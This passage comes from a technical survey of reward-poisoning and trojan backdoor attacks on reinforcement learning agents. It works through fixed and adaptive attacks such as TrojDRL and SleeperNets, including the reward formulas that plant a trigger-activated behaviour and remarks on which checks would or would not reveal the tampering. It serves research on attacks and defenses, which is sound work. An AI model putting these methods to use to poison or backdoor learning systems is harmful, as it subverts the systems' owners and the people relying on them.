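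On corridors with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states and a generous limit of $\Delta=2$, the number of steps the agent spent out of line with $\pi^\dagger$ grew roughly exponentially with length under the best non-adaptive attack found. Under the adaptive attacks it grew linearly, which is better than the theory guarantees. On the five-square corridor, the constructed fixed attack with $\Delta=0.2$ left the agent out of line with $\pi^\dagger$ for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps over 1,000 runs. The Fast Adaptive Attack with $\Delta=1$ needed about 30 steps, or 13 after refinement with TD3.

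The two headline figures come from different limits, so they overstate the benefit of watching the agent. When Zhang and colleagues varied $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 1, the non-adaptive attacks improved only a little, while the adaptive ones improved much more. At $\Delta=0.1$ the adaptive attacks were no better than the others, so knowing the agent's table helped only an attacker who could also make large changes. All the attacks worked even at 0.1, which is below the 0.132 at which the fixed attack's guarantee begins. This is consistent with the threshold being sufficient but not necessary. The theorems on thresholds assume a learning rate that shrinks over time, whereas the experiments held it at 0.9.

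In four experiments, TD3 on its own never taught all the target actions, apparently because it rarely reached the remote states. Two of the experiments used different corridors, and two used a ten-by-ten grid with different target policies. When TD3 started from the hand-made attack, it did well, and on the harder grid task it finished in about 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the hand-made attack.

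Much less of this work involves neural networks. In one appendix experiment, the attacker tried to ruin a trained DQN agent that balanced a pole on a cart, and the adaptive attacker did so faster than a crude one that subtracted a constant 1.1 from every reward. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked DQN, PPO and other deep learners without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics, but they too aimed only for a policy that performs badly.

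### A fixed change calculated in advance

A non-adaptive attacker can choose its reward changes precisely. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the environment but knows nothing about the learner except that it learns competently. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. Before training starts, the attacker computes the smallest change to the reward function that makes the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ better than every other policy by a margin $m$.

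With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ policies to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the 100 policies that differ from the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ in a single state. This leaves a convex problem that standard software solves in under a second. The problem always has a solution if the attacker can set rewards of any size.

For an agent that learns as it goes, they add the condition that the rewards for target actions stay as they are. The best attack is then a penalty on each other action $a$ in state $s$:

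$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\rho_{s,a}-\rho_{\pi^\dagger}+m}{\mu_{s,a}}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{\pi^\dagger}$ is the average reward under the target policy, $\rho_{s,a}$ is the average reward if the agent departs from that policy only by taking $a$ in $s$, and $\mu_{s,a}$ is the share of time that the departing agent spends in $s$. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 for a departure that would raise the average reward by 0.1 and have the agent spend a quarter of its time in $s$. If the departure would lower the average by more than the margin, the penalty is zero.

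This penalty is much more finely graded than TrojDRL's $\pm1$. It covers all the later consequences of an action, as an adaptive reward does, but the attacker computes it from a model of the environment instead of from the learner.

If the attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged, it alters rewards less often as training goes on. A competent learner has sublinear regret, meaning that the average reward it loses per step through poor choices shrinks towards zero. In the poisoned environment, the poor choices are departures from $\pi^\dagger$, so these become rare, and the attacker alters a reward only when one occurs. Rakhsha and colleagues tested this in a four-state environment with UCRL, a learner that is optimistic about actions it has seldom tried. The learner adopted the target policy, and the average change to the rewards per step fell towards zero. When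 they let the attacker alter the target policy's rewards too, the change to the reward function was smaller, but the attacker kept altering rewards at every step, and the total change grew in proportion to training time.

### When rewards have a floor and a ceiling

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removed the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. The attacker estimates average rewards from what it observes and penalizes each non-target action enough to cover the worst case, in which that action leads to the best possible rewards for the rest of the episode and the target action leads to the worst. If average rewards run from 0 to 1 and an episode has ten steps, the false reward for a wrong first step is about $-9$ plus the target action's reward. Over $T$ episodes, the total change to the rewards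 grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. The penalties shift as the attacker's estimates improve, but the attacker never looks at the learner's values, so the scheme fits neither of the 2020 definitions neatly.

A penalty of that size is impossible if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Rangi and colleagues prove with a small example that changing rewards alone then sometimes fails. The example has two states, two actions and two steps per episode. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and moving to the other state gives 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. An agent that starts in state 1 and always stays collects $0.25+0.25=0.5$. If it moves first and then stays, the attacker can cut the reward for the move to 0, but the agent still collects 0.6 in state 2, which is more than 0.5.

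The proof assumes that the attacker may not change the reward for a target action, the same condition that keeps the attacker's total changes small in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues. Without it, the attacker could lower the reward for staying in state 2 to 0.2, which is within bounds, and the agent would prefer to stay in both states. The bounds on the reward therefore block the attack here only if the attacker also wants to stop changing rewards once the agent obeys. If every episode began in state 1, the attacker could succeed and still stop, because an obedient agent would never reach state 2.

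Rangi and colleagues report that changing actions alone also fails in the bounded setting, but changing both actions and rewards works. Whenever the agent picks a wrong action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The agent then gains nothing later from its choice, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. The total amount of manipulation again grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

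*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later replaced such examples with a general test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker computes the largest margin by which it can make $\pi^\dagger$ the best policy while keeping the true rewards along the path that $\pi^\dagger$ takes. If the margin is positive, an attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards. If it is zero or negative, some standard learner will resist every such attack. In the two-state example, the margin is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$.

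They tried the test on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded on at least 97 per cent of the approximations that the test rated vulnerable and failed on 88 to 95 per cent of those it rated robust. However, the same task could be rated vulnerable or robust depending on which approximation the training produced, so a "robust" rating for an approximation gives no assurance about the original task.

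### What changes when there is a trigger

The speed result transfers least to trojan attacks. The fixed attack on the corridor was slow because the agent had to wander to a remote square before the attacker could teach it anything there. A trojan attacker can create the triggered state immediately by stamping the trigger on whatever the agent is observing. The attacker still needs the agent to try the target action now and then, but with only a handful of actions the wait is short. Any advantage adaptive rewards have in trojan attacks must come from something other than luring the agent across the environment.

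A policy replacement attacker can also stop interfering once the agent follows the target policy, but this doesn't carry over to trojan attacks. A trojan attacker makes an alteration every time it shows the trigger and, judging by TrojDRL's single-block experiments, has to keep showing it.

In return, the trojan attacker is free of the rule in Rangi and colleagues' proof. A triggered state has no true reward to preserve, so the attacker can rewrite the reward for the target action too, as in the 2024 formulation of Rathbun and colleagues. (Bounded rewards still hamper trojans, because a payment within the normal range may not outweigh the rest of the episode.)

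The attack on the car's bend needed changes of only 0.91 because the attacker could spread them over the whole drive, cutting the reward for each later step on the road from 1 to 0.09. A trojan attacker wants the car to drive normally when the trigger is absent and must leave the rewards between benign states unchanged. The change on the one step where the checkerboard appears therefore has to outweigh the reward for the entire remaining drive. This is why the static thresholds in the earlier example are 4.5 and 49.5, while the spread-out attack needs changes of less than 1 at either discount factor.

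## Two environments in which a fixed bonus fails, 2024

In the driving example, a static attacker succeeds by choosing a large enough $c$. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small environments to show that this does not work everywhere. In one, the agent refuses the target action even though the attacker rewards it. In the other, the agent takes the target action when triggered but does its ordinary task less well than it could. They concluded that static poisoning cannot secure both of the attacker's aims, "irrespective of how large c or β are". The proofs establish less than that, and one contains a slip, but both environments expose real weaknesses in the method.

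Each environment has two actions, the target action $a^+$ and an ordinary action $a_1$. In a triggered state, the attacker gives a reward of $c$ for $a^+$ and $-c$ for $a_1$. In all other states, the agent receives its true reward. The only randomness is whether the next state carries the trigger.

### Refusing the bonus in order to survive

The first environment has three states, called Start, Survive and Terminate. In Start, $a^+$ leads to Terminate and ends the episode, while $a_1$ leads to Survive. Neither action earns any true reward. In Survive, the agent stays and earns a true reward of $c$ at every step, whichever action it takes. This equals the attacker's bonus.

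Suppose the trigger appears in Start. If the agent takes $a^+$, it earns $c$ and nothing more. If it takes $a_1$, it loses $c$ now and then earns $c$ at every later step. The poisoning rate makes no difference, because an agent that sees the trigger again in Survive can take $a^+$ and still earn $c$. The printed proof puts the value of refusing at

$$-c+\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}c\gamma^i=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-c$$

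which is more than $c$ whenever $\gamma>1/2$. But the first reward in Survive arrives one step after the choice, so the sum should start at $i=1$. The comparison then becomes

$$-c+\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}>c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\gamma>\frac{2}{3}$$

Rathbun and colleagues left the sum unchanged in the conference version. The error matters little, since a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 is well above either threshold. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, obeying the trigger is worth 1 and refusing is worth $-1+9=8$.

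The attacker picks $c$ first, and the proof then constructs an environment whose true rewards equal $c$, so if the attacker doubles the bonus, the reward for surviving doubles too. This shows that every choice of $c$ and $\beta$ fails in some environment, but not that any single environment defeats every choice.

To see what a larger bonus can do, hold the reward for surviving at 1. This is the car on the left-hand bend, provided that the road after the bend is so easy that one wrong turn there does no harm. An agent in Survive now earns $1$ on benign steps and $c$ on triggered ones, so it obeys the trigger in Start only if

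$$2c>\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(1-\beta+\beta c\big)$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, $c$ must exceed about 4.6 when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 65 when $\gamma=0.99$. The earlier estimate, which ignored later triggers, gave 4.5 and 49.5. An attacker who knew this environment could still succeed by making $c$ large enough.

The increase from 49.5 to 65 comes from the bonuses that the agent expects to collect later. Raising $c$ makes obeying more attractive now, but it also makes survival more attractive, because a surviving agent will see the trigger again. If Survive pays nothing of its own, these later bonuses are the only reason to refuse, and the comparison is

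$$-c+\frac{\gamma\beta c}{1-\gamma}>c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\gamma>\frac{2}{2+\beta}$$

Here $c$ cancels, so above this threshold no bonus is large enough. The same threshold applies when Survive gives a reward of 1. Every value of $c$ can therefore fail in a single environment, but only under strict conditions. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, $\gamma$ must be above about 0.9975. At $\gamma=0.99$, the attacker would have to show the trigger on more than 2 per cent of steps, four times the rate in the car-racing experiment.

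### Taking the slow route to collect more bonuses

The second environment is a race with two routes to the same finish. From Start, $a^+$ puts the agent on the fast route (Fast1, Fast2, Finish) and $a_1$ puts it on the slow one (Slow1, Slow2, Slow3, Finish). After that, both actions move the agent to the next state on its route. The step into Finish gives a reward of $c$, and every other step gives none. A clean agent takes the fast route because it gets the reward one step sooner.

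The trigger works perfectly here. On either route the agent loses nothing by obeying, and in Start the target action is also the correct one. The trouble is in the benign Start state, where no trigger is present. A poisoned agent has learned that each step carries a probability $\beta$ of a bonus, and the slow route has one more step on which to receive it. The values of the two routes are

$$\text{slow: }\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2\beta c+\gamma^3c,\qquad \text{fast: }\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2c$$

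The slow route is the better choice when $\gamma>1-\beta$, which means above 0.995 when the poisoning rate $\beta$ is 0.5 per cent. The prize and the bonus are both $c$, so a trigger on the last step changes nothing.

Because the prize grows with the bonus, $c$ cancels again, which hides how much the size of the bonus matters. With a prize of 1, the slow route wins when

$$\gamma>1-\beta c$$

The average bonus per step is $\beta c$. The largest bonus in the paper's main comparison on the simulated highway was $c=40$. With $\beta=0.5$ per cent, the average bonus is 0.2, and the threshold falls from 0.995 to 0.8. This simple calculation assumes that the last step never carries the trigger. If it can, the threshold is $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta+\beta c)$, or about 0.83.

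In the printed example, the agent reaches the same prize one step late, so it keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the best possible return and loses $1-\gamma$. Since the example requires $\gamma>1-\beta$, this loss is always smaller than the poisoning rate $\beta$. A loss of half a per cent would be indistinguishable from noise in any experiment in this literature.

A small change to the race makes the harm serious. The agent now stands next to the finish, where it can either take $a_1$ and collect a prize of 1 or stay indefinitely by repeating the target action. Waiting one more step is worthwhile if $\gamma\beta c>1-\gamma$. If this condition holds, it holds at every step, so the agent never finishes and its true return is zero. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a poisoning rate $\beta$ of 0.5 per cent, a bonus $c$ just above 2 is enough.

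### When a fixed bonus does succeed

The paper gives no general condition under which static poisoning works, but one follows from the same kind of comparison. Suppose the agent is in a triggered state and will obey every later trigger, and let $a'$ be some alternative to $a^+$. Let $\Delta V$ be the discounted true reward that the agent earns on benign steps from the next state onwards if it takes $a'$, minus the same total if it takes $a^+$. Let $\Delta N$ be the corresponding difference in the discounted number of triggered steps.

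The target action pays $c$ now and the alternative pays $-c$, so refusing costs the agent $2c$. In return it gains $\gamma\Delta V$ in true reward and $\gamma c\,\Delta N$ in later bonuses. The target action is better when

$$c\,(2-\gamma\,\Delta N)>\gamma\,\Delta V$$

The agent's best policy takes the target action in every triggered state only if this condition holds in each of those states and against every alternative action. In the survival example, with a reward of 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$ per cent, $\Delta V$ is 9.95 and $\Delta N$ is 0.05. The condition becomes $1.955\,c>8.955$, so $c$ must again exceed about 4.6.

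When $\gamma\Delta N$ reaches 2, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so no value of $c$ can outweigh a positive $\Delta V$. The agent loses $2c$ by refusing a bonus of $c$ and accepting a penalty of $c$, but it gains access to later bonuses worth at least $2c$ after discounting. Raising $c$ therefore increases both the loss and the gain from refusing.

If the two actions lead to the same number of later triggers, $\Delta N$ is zero and the condition reduces to $2c>\gamma\Delta V$, which essentially compares the bonus with BadRL's attack value. If the target action keeps the episode going longer than the alternatives, $\Delta N$ is negative and a smaller bonus is enough.

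If obeying the trigger always ends the episode, as it does for a car on a cliff road where any wrong turn is fatal, the agent can collect at most one more bonus after refusing, so $\gamma\Delta N$ stays below 1 and a large enough $c$ always works. For every bonus to fail in the survival example, the target action must be fatal in one state and harmless in many later ones, as it is for a car that meets one dangerous bend followed by a long, easy road.

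The discounted number of later triggers can never exceed $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma\Delta N$ stays below 2 in every environment when $\gamma<2/(2+\beta)$. Below that threshold, if the true rewards are bounded, a sufficiently large fixed bonus always plants the behaviour. This result does not cover the bonus's effect on the ordinary task.

The condition also fits Rathbun and colleagues' explanation of the differences between their test environments. They attribute the poor results of step-by-step attacks on Highway Merge to collisions that a badly timed move to the right can cause, which corresponds to a large $\Delta V$. In Bitcoin trading, where most attacks succeeded, $\Delta V$ is small because the agent can soon undo a bad trade.

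### The price of a larger bonus

An attacker who raises $c$ to pass this test also raises $\beta c$, the average bonus per step, which increases the agent's incentive to take slow routes. The attacker also cannot compute the required $c$ with a single division, because $\Delta V$ and $\Delta N$ depend on how the agent behaves in benign states, and that behaviour can change as $c$ grows.

The two examples show how quickly these demands conflict. In this table, Survive gives a reward of 1 per step, the reward for finishing the race is 1, the trigger can appear at any step, and the poisoning rate is 0.5 per cent.

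| Discount factor | To plant the behaviour in the survival example, $c$ must exceed | To keep the agent on the fast route in the race, $c$ must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 0.997 | 977 | 0.6 |
| 0.999 | No value works | 0.2 |

Now imagine a single environment in which each episode begins, at random, in either the survival example or the race. Setting the two limits equal shows that no fixed bonus can achieve both aims there once

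$$\gamma\beta>2(1-\gamma)^2$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, every $c$ fails in the combined environment at a discount factor of about 0.951. This is a stronger case against static poisoning than either example alone, because the failure occurs at an ordinary discount factor instead of one above 0.9975.

The attacker can also show the trigger less often. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, any $c$ between about 50 and 101 satisfies both conditions in the combined environment. The same approach works for any environment with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The attacker picks a $c$ larger than half the greatest difference between the values of any two states, then lowers $\beta$ until the bonuses and the forced target actions shift the benign values by less than the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. The best policy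 in the poisoned process then takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and does the ordinary task perfectly.

For a known environment, some pair of constants always works in principle. The 2024 proofs show that no single pair works for all environments. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) omits this qualification when it cites the earlier result as proof that static rewards are insufficient for the attacker's objectives. That claim is fair for an attacker who must fix the constants without knowing the task, but too strong for one who can tune them.

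The comparison of optimal policies leaves out the practical difficulties of tuning. The attacker needs to know the task's rewards and discount factor, or find constants that work by experiment. A very rare trigger also gives the agent few examples to learn from. In Breakout, TrojDRL's success rate fell sharply at very low poisoning rates. The rare, large rewards that satisfy the theory may therefore be the hardest for a neural network to learn from.

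The workable range of $c$ can be narrow. In their 2024 experiments, Rathbun and colleagues looked in each environment for the smallest $c$ at which the static attacks had some success and the largest that did not significantly damage the agent's ordinary return. The ranges were 1 to 5 for the two Atari games, 5 to 10 for car racing, 0.5 to 1 for the wheeled robot and 30 to 40 for Highway Merge, so no single value falls inside all of them. Even the upper limits were not always safe, since agents poisoned with TrojDRL's weak version kept only 27 per cent of a clean agent's return on car racing at $c=10$.

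On Highway Merge, with the poisoning rate held at 0.5 per cent, raising $c$ from 10 to 40 increased the weak TrojDRL attack's success rate from 4 to 57 per cent and reduced its benign return from 98 to 90 per cent of a clean agent's. A further increase to 50 left both figures almost unchanged. The theory predicts this trade-off, but the success rates varied widely between runs, and the experiment does not show whether the agent was seeking out extra bonuses.

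### How much depends on paying a bonus at all

Both examples rely on the rule that the bonus and the penalty have the same size. If the attacker pays $b$ for the target action and $-p$ for any other, the condition for obeying becomes

$$b+p>\gamma\,\Delta V+\gamma b\,\Delta N$$

With $b=0$, the later triggers no longer matter, and a large enough penalty works at any discount factor below 1. The agent in the race also has no bonuses to collect, so it has no reason to take the slow route. The policy replacement attack of Rakhsha and colleagues already had this form. Its rewards were also fixed in advance, so the later bonuses are a problem because of the symmetric $\pm c$, not because the rewards are fixed.

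A fixed penalty still creates two problems for the attacker. The agent learns that it will have to take the target action whenever the trigger appears, so it may avoid places where that action is dangerous even when no trigger is present. The penalty must also exceed everything the agent loses by taking the target action, which is about 98 in the survival example with a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. In response, Rathbun and colleagues proposed adaptive rewards that cancel these later losses, but these can also require very large changes. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses the harder case in which every false reward must stay within fixed bounds.

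## Rewards computed from the agent's own values, 2024

In the survival example, a fixed bonus fails because an agent that refuses the target action earns later rewards worth more than the bonus. In the race, the agent takes a slower route to collect more bonuses. Rathbun and colleagues designed a separate remedy for each problem. In value cancellation, when the agent acts in a triggered state, the attacker subtracts the value of the next state from the reward, so later rewards stop affecting the choice. In the previous-step correction, the attacker adjusts the reward on the step before a triggered state by the difference between that state's value with and without the trigger. This keeps the trigger from changing the value of the states that lead up to it. Both amounts depend on how well the agent currently plays, so the attacker has to recompute them throughout training.

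### The reward rule

Write $V'_\pi(s)$ for the value of state $s$ to an agent that follows policy $\pi$ in the poisoned process $M'$. As before, $\bar s$ is the benign state underlying $s$. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$R'_\pi(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}R(s,a,s') & s\in S,\ s'\in S\\[2pt] R(s,a,\bar s')-\gamma V'_\pi(s')+\gamma V'_\pi(\bar s') & s\in S,\ s'\in S_\delta\\[2pt] \mathbb 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V'_\pi(s') & s\in S_\delta\end{cases}$$

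The symbol $\mathbb 1[a=a^+]$ stands for 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it did not.

The top line covers steps between two benign states, where the agent gets its true reward. These make up about 99 per cent of steps at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. The middle line is the previous-step correction, which applies when the agent enters a triggered state. The attacker keeps the true reward, subtracts the discounted value of the triggered state, and adds the discounted value of the same state without the trigger. The bottom line applies when the agent acts in a triggered state. The attacker replaces the true reward with 1 or 0, minus the discounted value of the next state.

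In the survival example, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, the figures are the same as for the car on the bend. The attacker records 1 for obeying and $-9$ for refusing, and the later rewards bring the value of refusing back to exactly zero. In the race, the correction subtracts in advance the return the agent will get from the triggered state and replaces it with the ordinary value of the route. An extra step on the slow route therefore adds nothing to the return, and the agent goes back to the fast route.

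### How the terms cancel

Putting the bottom line of the rule into the Bellman equation for a triggered state $s$ gives

$$V'_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T'(s,a,s')\big[\mathbb 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V'_\pi(s')+\gamma V'_\pi(s')\big]=\pi(s,a^+)$$

The two terms in $V'_\pi(s')$ cancel and the transition probabilities add up to 1, so the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. This is the paper's first lemma. An agent that takes the target action a quarter of the time values the state at 0.25, whether the action leads into a ditch or along an empty road, and it can raise that value only by taking the action more often.

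For a benign state the next state can arrive with or without the trigger. Without it, the agent gets the true reward and the next state's discounted value, $R(s,a,s')+\gamma V'_\pi(s')$. With the trigger, it gets

$$R(s,a,s')-\gamma V'_\pi(\delta(s'))+\gamma V'_\pi(s')+\gamma V'_\pi(\delta(s'))=R(s,a,s')+\gamma V'_\pi(s')$$

which is the same amount. The two cases have probabilities $1-\beta$ and $\beta$, so the poisoning rate drops out:

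$$V'_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V'_\pi(s')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the true environment, so benign states keep their true values provided the equation has only one solution. Rathbun and colleagues prove that it does using the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, but there is a shorter argument. Let $D$ be the largest gap between $V'_\pi$ and the true value in any benign state. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap in each state is at most $\gamma$ times an average of the gaps in the states that follow. So $D\le\gamma D$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the paper works backwards from the last step, after which there are no future values.

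The second lemma holds for every policy, whatever the agent does when it sees the trigger. Suppose one car steers into the ditch at every checkerboard and another ignores checkerboards. If they drive identically on a clear road, the value of a clear road in $M'$ is the same for both, because the attacker's rewards offset the first car's crashes. With a fixed penalty, these values can differ, and the agent can learn to avoid places where obeying the trigger is dangerous.

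### From values to learning

Two theorems follow. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a policy has the highest possible value in all triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with certainty in each of them. Because benign values are equal in $M'$ and $M$, a policy is optimal in the benign states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in the true environment. One policy can achieve both of the attacker's aims, since the value of each kind of state depends only on what the agent does in states of that kind. This is true at any poisoning rate below 1, even one so low that the agent would hardly ever encounter a trigger, but the theorems describe the best policy and not the process of finding it.

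From there, Rathbun and colleagues conclude that an algorithm which maximises return must end up with a policy that meets both aims. That step needs more care than the paper gives it, because $R'_\pi$ changes with the policy. In an ordinary decision process, "optimal" has a plain meaning because the rewards are the same for every policy, but the theorems here compare each policy's value under its own rewards. A learning agent instead treats the rewards computed for its present policy as plain numbers and shifts towards the actions that look better according to them. With some policy-dependent rewards, such an agent could move steadily away from the policy that is optimal in the theorems' sense.

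The action values show that it doesn't happen with this rule. Keep the policy $\pi$ fixed, and with it the rewards, and ask what one action is worth:

$$Q'_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb 1[a=a^+] & s\in S_\delta\\ Q_\pi(s,a) & s\in S\end{cases}$$

In a triggered state, the target action has value 1 and every other action has value 0, no matter how the agent currently behaves. If the agent chooses the target action with probability $p$, the advantages are $1-p$ for that action and $-p$ for the others, so at $p=0.25$ they are 0.75 and $-0.25$. TrojDRL's advantages were twice as large, 1.5 and $-0.5$, because its two rewards are 2 apart instead of 1, but those figures held only when later rewards didn't matter. Under the adaptive rule, the advantages for a given $p$ are the same in every triggered state of every task. In a benign state, each action keeps its value from the true environment, so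 the agent gets the same updates as in clean training.

After the update, the attacker recomputes the rewards for the new policy $\pi'$, so both lines of the formula hold for $\pi'$. In the true environment, moving probability towards better actions in each state never lowers the value of any state. By the second lemma, the same improvement appears in $M'$. The agent therefore improves at its ordinary task each round exactly as it would without an attacker, while its probability of taking the target action in triggered states only goes up. In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues stated the guarantee for their next attack in a more useful form, which is that the target action has the highest action value in every triggered state under every policy.

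### The resemblance to reward shaping

Engineers have long altered rewards for honest reasons. When a task pays only at the very end, they may add smaller rewards along the way, which is reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these additions leave the set of optimal policies unchanged if they have the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the argument. Along any path, each potential that one step adds is taken away by the next, and what remains in the end is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the same result appears as a statement about optimal action values: shaping lowers all of them in a state by $\Phi(s)$, so their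 order stays the same. The potential may even change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, provided that it is zero in the final states of an episode.

The previous-step correction has the form of the first half of a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s')$. Let the potential $\Phi$ be zero in benign states and $V'_\pi(\bar s)-V'_\pi(s)$ in a triggered state $s$. Then $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering the triggered state is the correction. Shaping would subtract the same potential on leaving that state, but the attacker replaces that step's reward with their own. Errors in the attacker's value estimates therefore do far more harm than a poor choice of shaping potential, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged because shaping removes on the next step whatever it adds on one. If the attacker overestimates the benign value of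 a state by 10, nothing removes the error, and at $\gamma=0.99$ and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent the preceding action looks about 0.05 better than it is. Bahrpeyma separates shaping, which adds to the task's reward, from methods that replace it, and confines the shaping theorems to additions. A replacement needs its own proof, which the second lemma provides for the benign states. In triggered states the attacker wants to change the optimal action, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

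### What the guarantee costs

Consider a car that earns a reward of 0.5 for every step on the road and never leaves it. At $\gamma=0.99$, every benign state is worth $0.5/0.01=50$. The agent has already learned to obey the trigger, so a triggered state is worth 1. The trigger now appears on a wide, straight road, where a single turn of the wheel does no damage and the next state is worth 50 whatever the agent does. The attacker's rewards are

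$$\text{target action: }1-0.99\times50=-48.5,\qquad\text{any other action: }0-0.99\times50=-49.5$$

and the correction on the step before is

$$-0.99\times1+0.99\times50=+48.51$$

The true reward on both steps was 0.5, but the recorded rewards are 49.01 and then $-48.5$. Anyone reading the record would see a large reward for no apparent reason and, one step later, a heavy punishment for obeying. The punishment for disobeying is greater by only 1, and the attacker relies entirely on that difference to teach the agent to obey.

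The discounted total over the two steps is $49.01-0.99\times48.5=0.995$, the same as for two true rewards of 0.5. Checking an episode's discounted return would therefore not reveal the poisoning, but checking the individual rewards would.

The guarantee can require very large changes to the reward. Their size depends on the value of the next state, which can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for true rewards between 0 and 1. The false reward can therefore be as low as $-9$ at $\gamma=0.9$, $-99$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $-999$ at $\gamma=0.999$, with a correction nearly as large in the other direction. Rathbun and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their attack, since the changes can grow without limit in an arbitrary environment. Clipping rewards or checking for outliers is an obvious defense, which they expected.

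The large reward change is also unnecessary on the straight road. Both actions lead to states of equal value there, so any fixed bonus above zero would make the target action the better one. The adaptive rule cancels the whole value of the next state, not just the part that differs between the actions. It therefore makes its largest changes where the agent expects the most future reward, even if taking the target action there is not dangerous. In exchange, the attacker gets a single rule that works in every state, including those the attacker has never examined.

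### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally. If a real road had a checkerboard sign on it, the agent would sometimes receive the true reward for that image and sometimes the attacker's, and it would learn an average of the two, weighted by how often each occurred. If natural checkerboards are rare in training compared with the attacker's, this average is still close to what the attacker intended, so the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly in practice.

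It also assumes that the trigger is invertible, so that each triggered state comes from exactly one benign state. The second lemma relies on this to turn a sum over triggered next states into a sum over benign ones. A patch that hid the only pixels by which two road scenes differ would break the assumption. Rathbun and colleagues reply that the attacker always sees the clean state before adding the trigger, and so never has to recover it from the triggered one. This seems right, because the attacker can still use the value of the actual scene, and the triggered image's value is the probability of the target action in either case.

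The requirement for exact values is much harder to meet. The rule uses $V'_\pi$ for the agent's current policy, in every state, after every update. The attacker doesn't have these values, and the victim's own network only approximates them.

Finally, the learner has to reach an optimal policy, or at least keep improving in the way the action values describe, so the paper's claim is for success "in the limit". The separation between the two aims is doubtful because a neural network uses the same weights for triggered and benign states, and an update meant for one kind of state also changes the agent's behaviour in the other. The proof does not bound this interference.

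The actions must also be discrete, a condition included in the definition of the victim's task. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the probability of choosing exactly the target is zero, so by the first lemma every triggered state is worth zero under every policy and the first theorem is of no use. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues adapted the rule to such tasks by making the reward depend on the distance between the chosen action and the target, and found that the attack performed poorly.

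### Estimating the values from a finished episode

Rathbun and colleagues named their practical attack SleeperNets. It relies on after-episode access. The agent first plays an episode in the true environment with no interference. The attacker then picks a random share $\beta$ of the steps in the record $H$ and, for each one, estimates the value of the state and of its successor by adding up the discounted rewards that actually came afterwards:

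$$\hat V(s_t,H)=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Next, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation, replaces the reward on that step, corrects the reward on the step before, and lets the victim train on the altered record. If the chosen step is the last of the episode, the rule sets the estimate for the next state to zero. If it is the first, no correction is needed because there is no earlier decision to protect.

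The replacement reward differs a little from the one in the theory:

$$r_t\leftarrow\pm c-\alpha\,\gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1},H)$$

with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. The constant $c$ has the same role as in static poisoning. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the future the attacker cancels. At $\alpha=1$ the cancellation is complete. At $\alpha=0$ the triggered step carries the same fixed $\pm c$ that TrojDRL uses, and only the correction on the step before adapts to the agent.

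The combined effect of the two settings follows from the action values. Let $\Delta V$ be the value of the state that some other action leads to, minus the value of the state that the target action leads to. If the correction is exact, and leaving aside the rare case of two triggers in a row, the target action is better when

$$2c>(1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\Delta V$$

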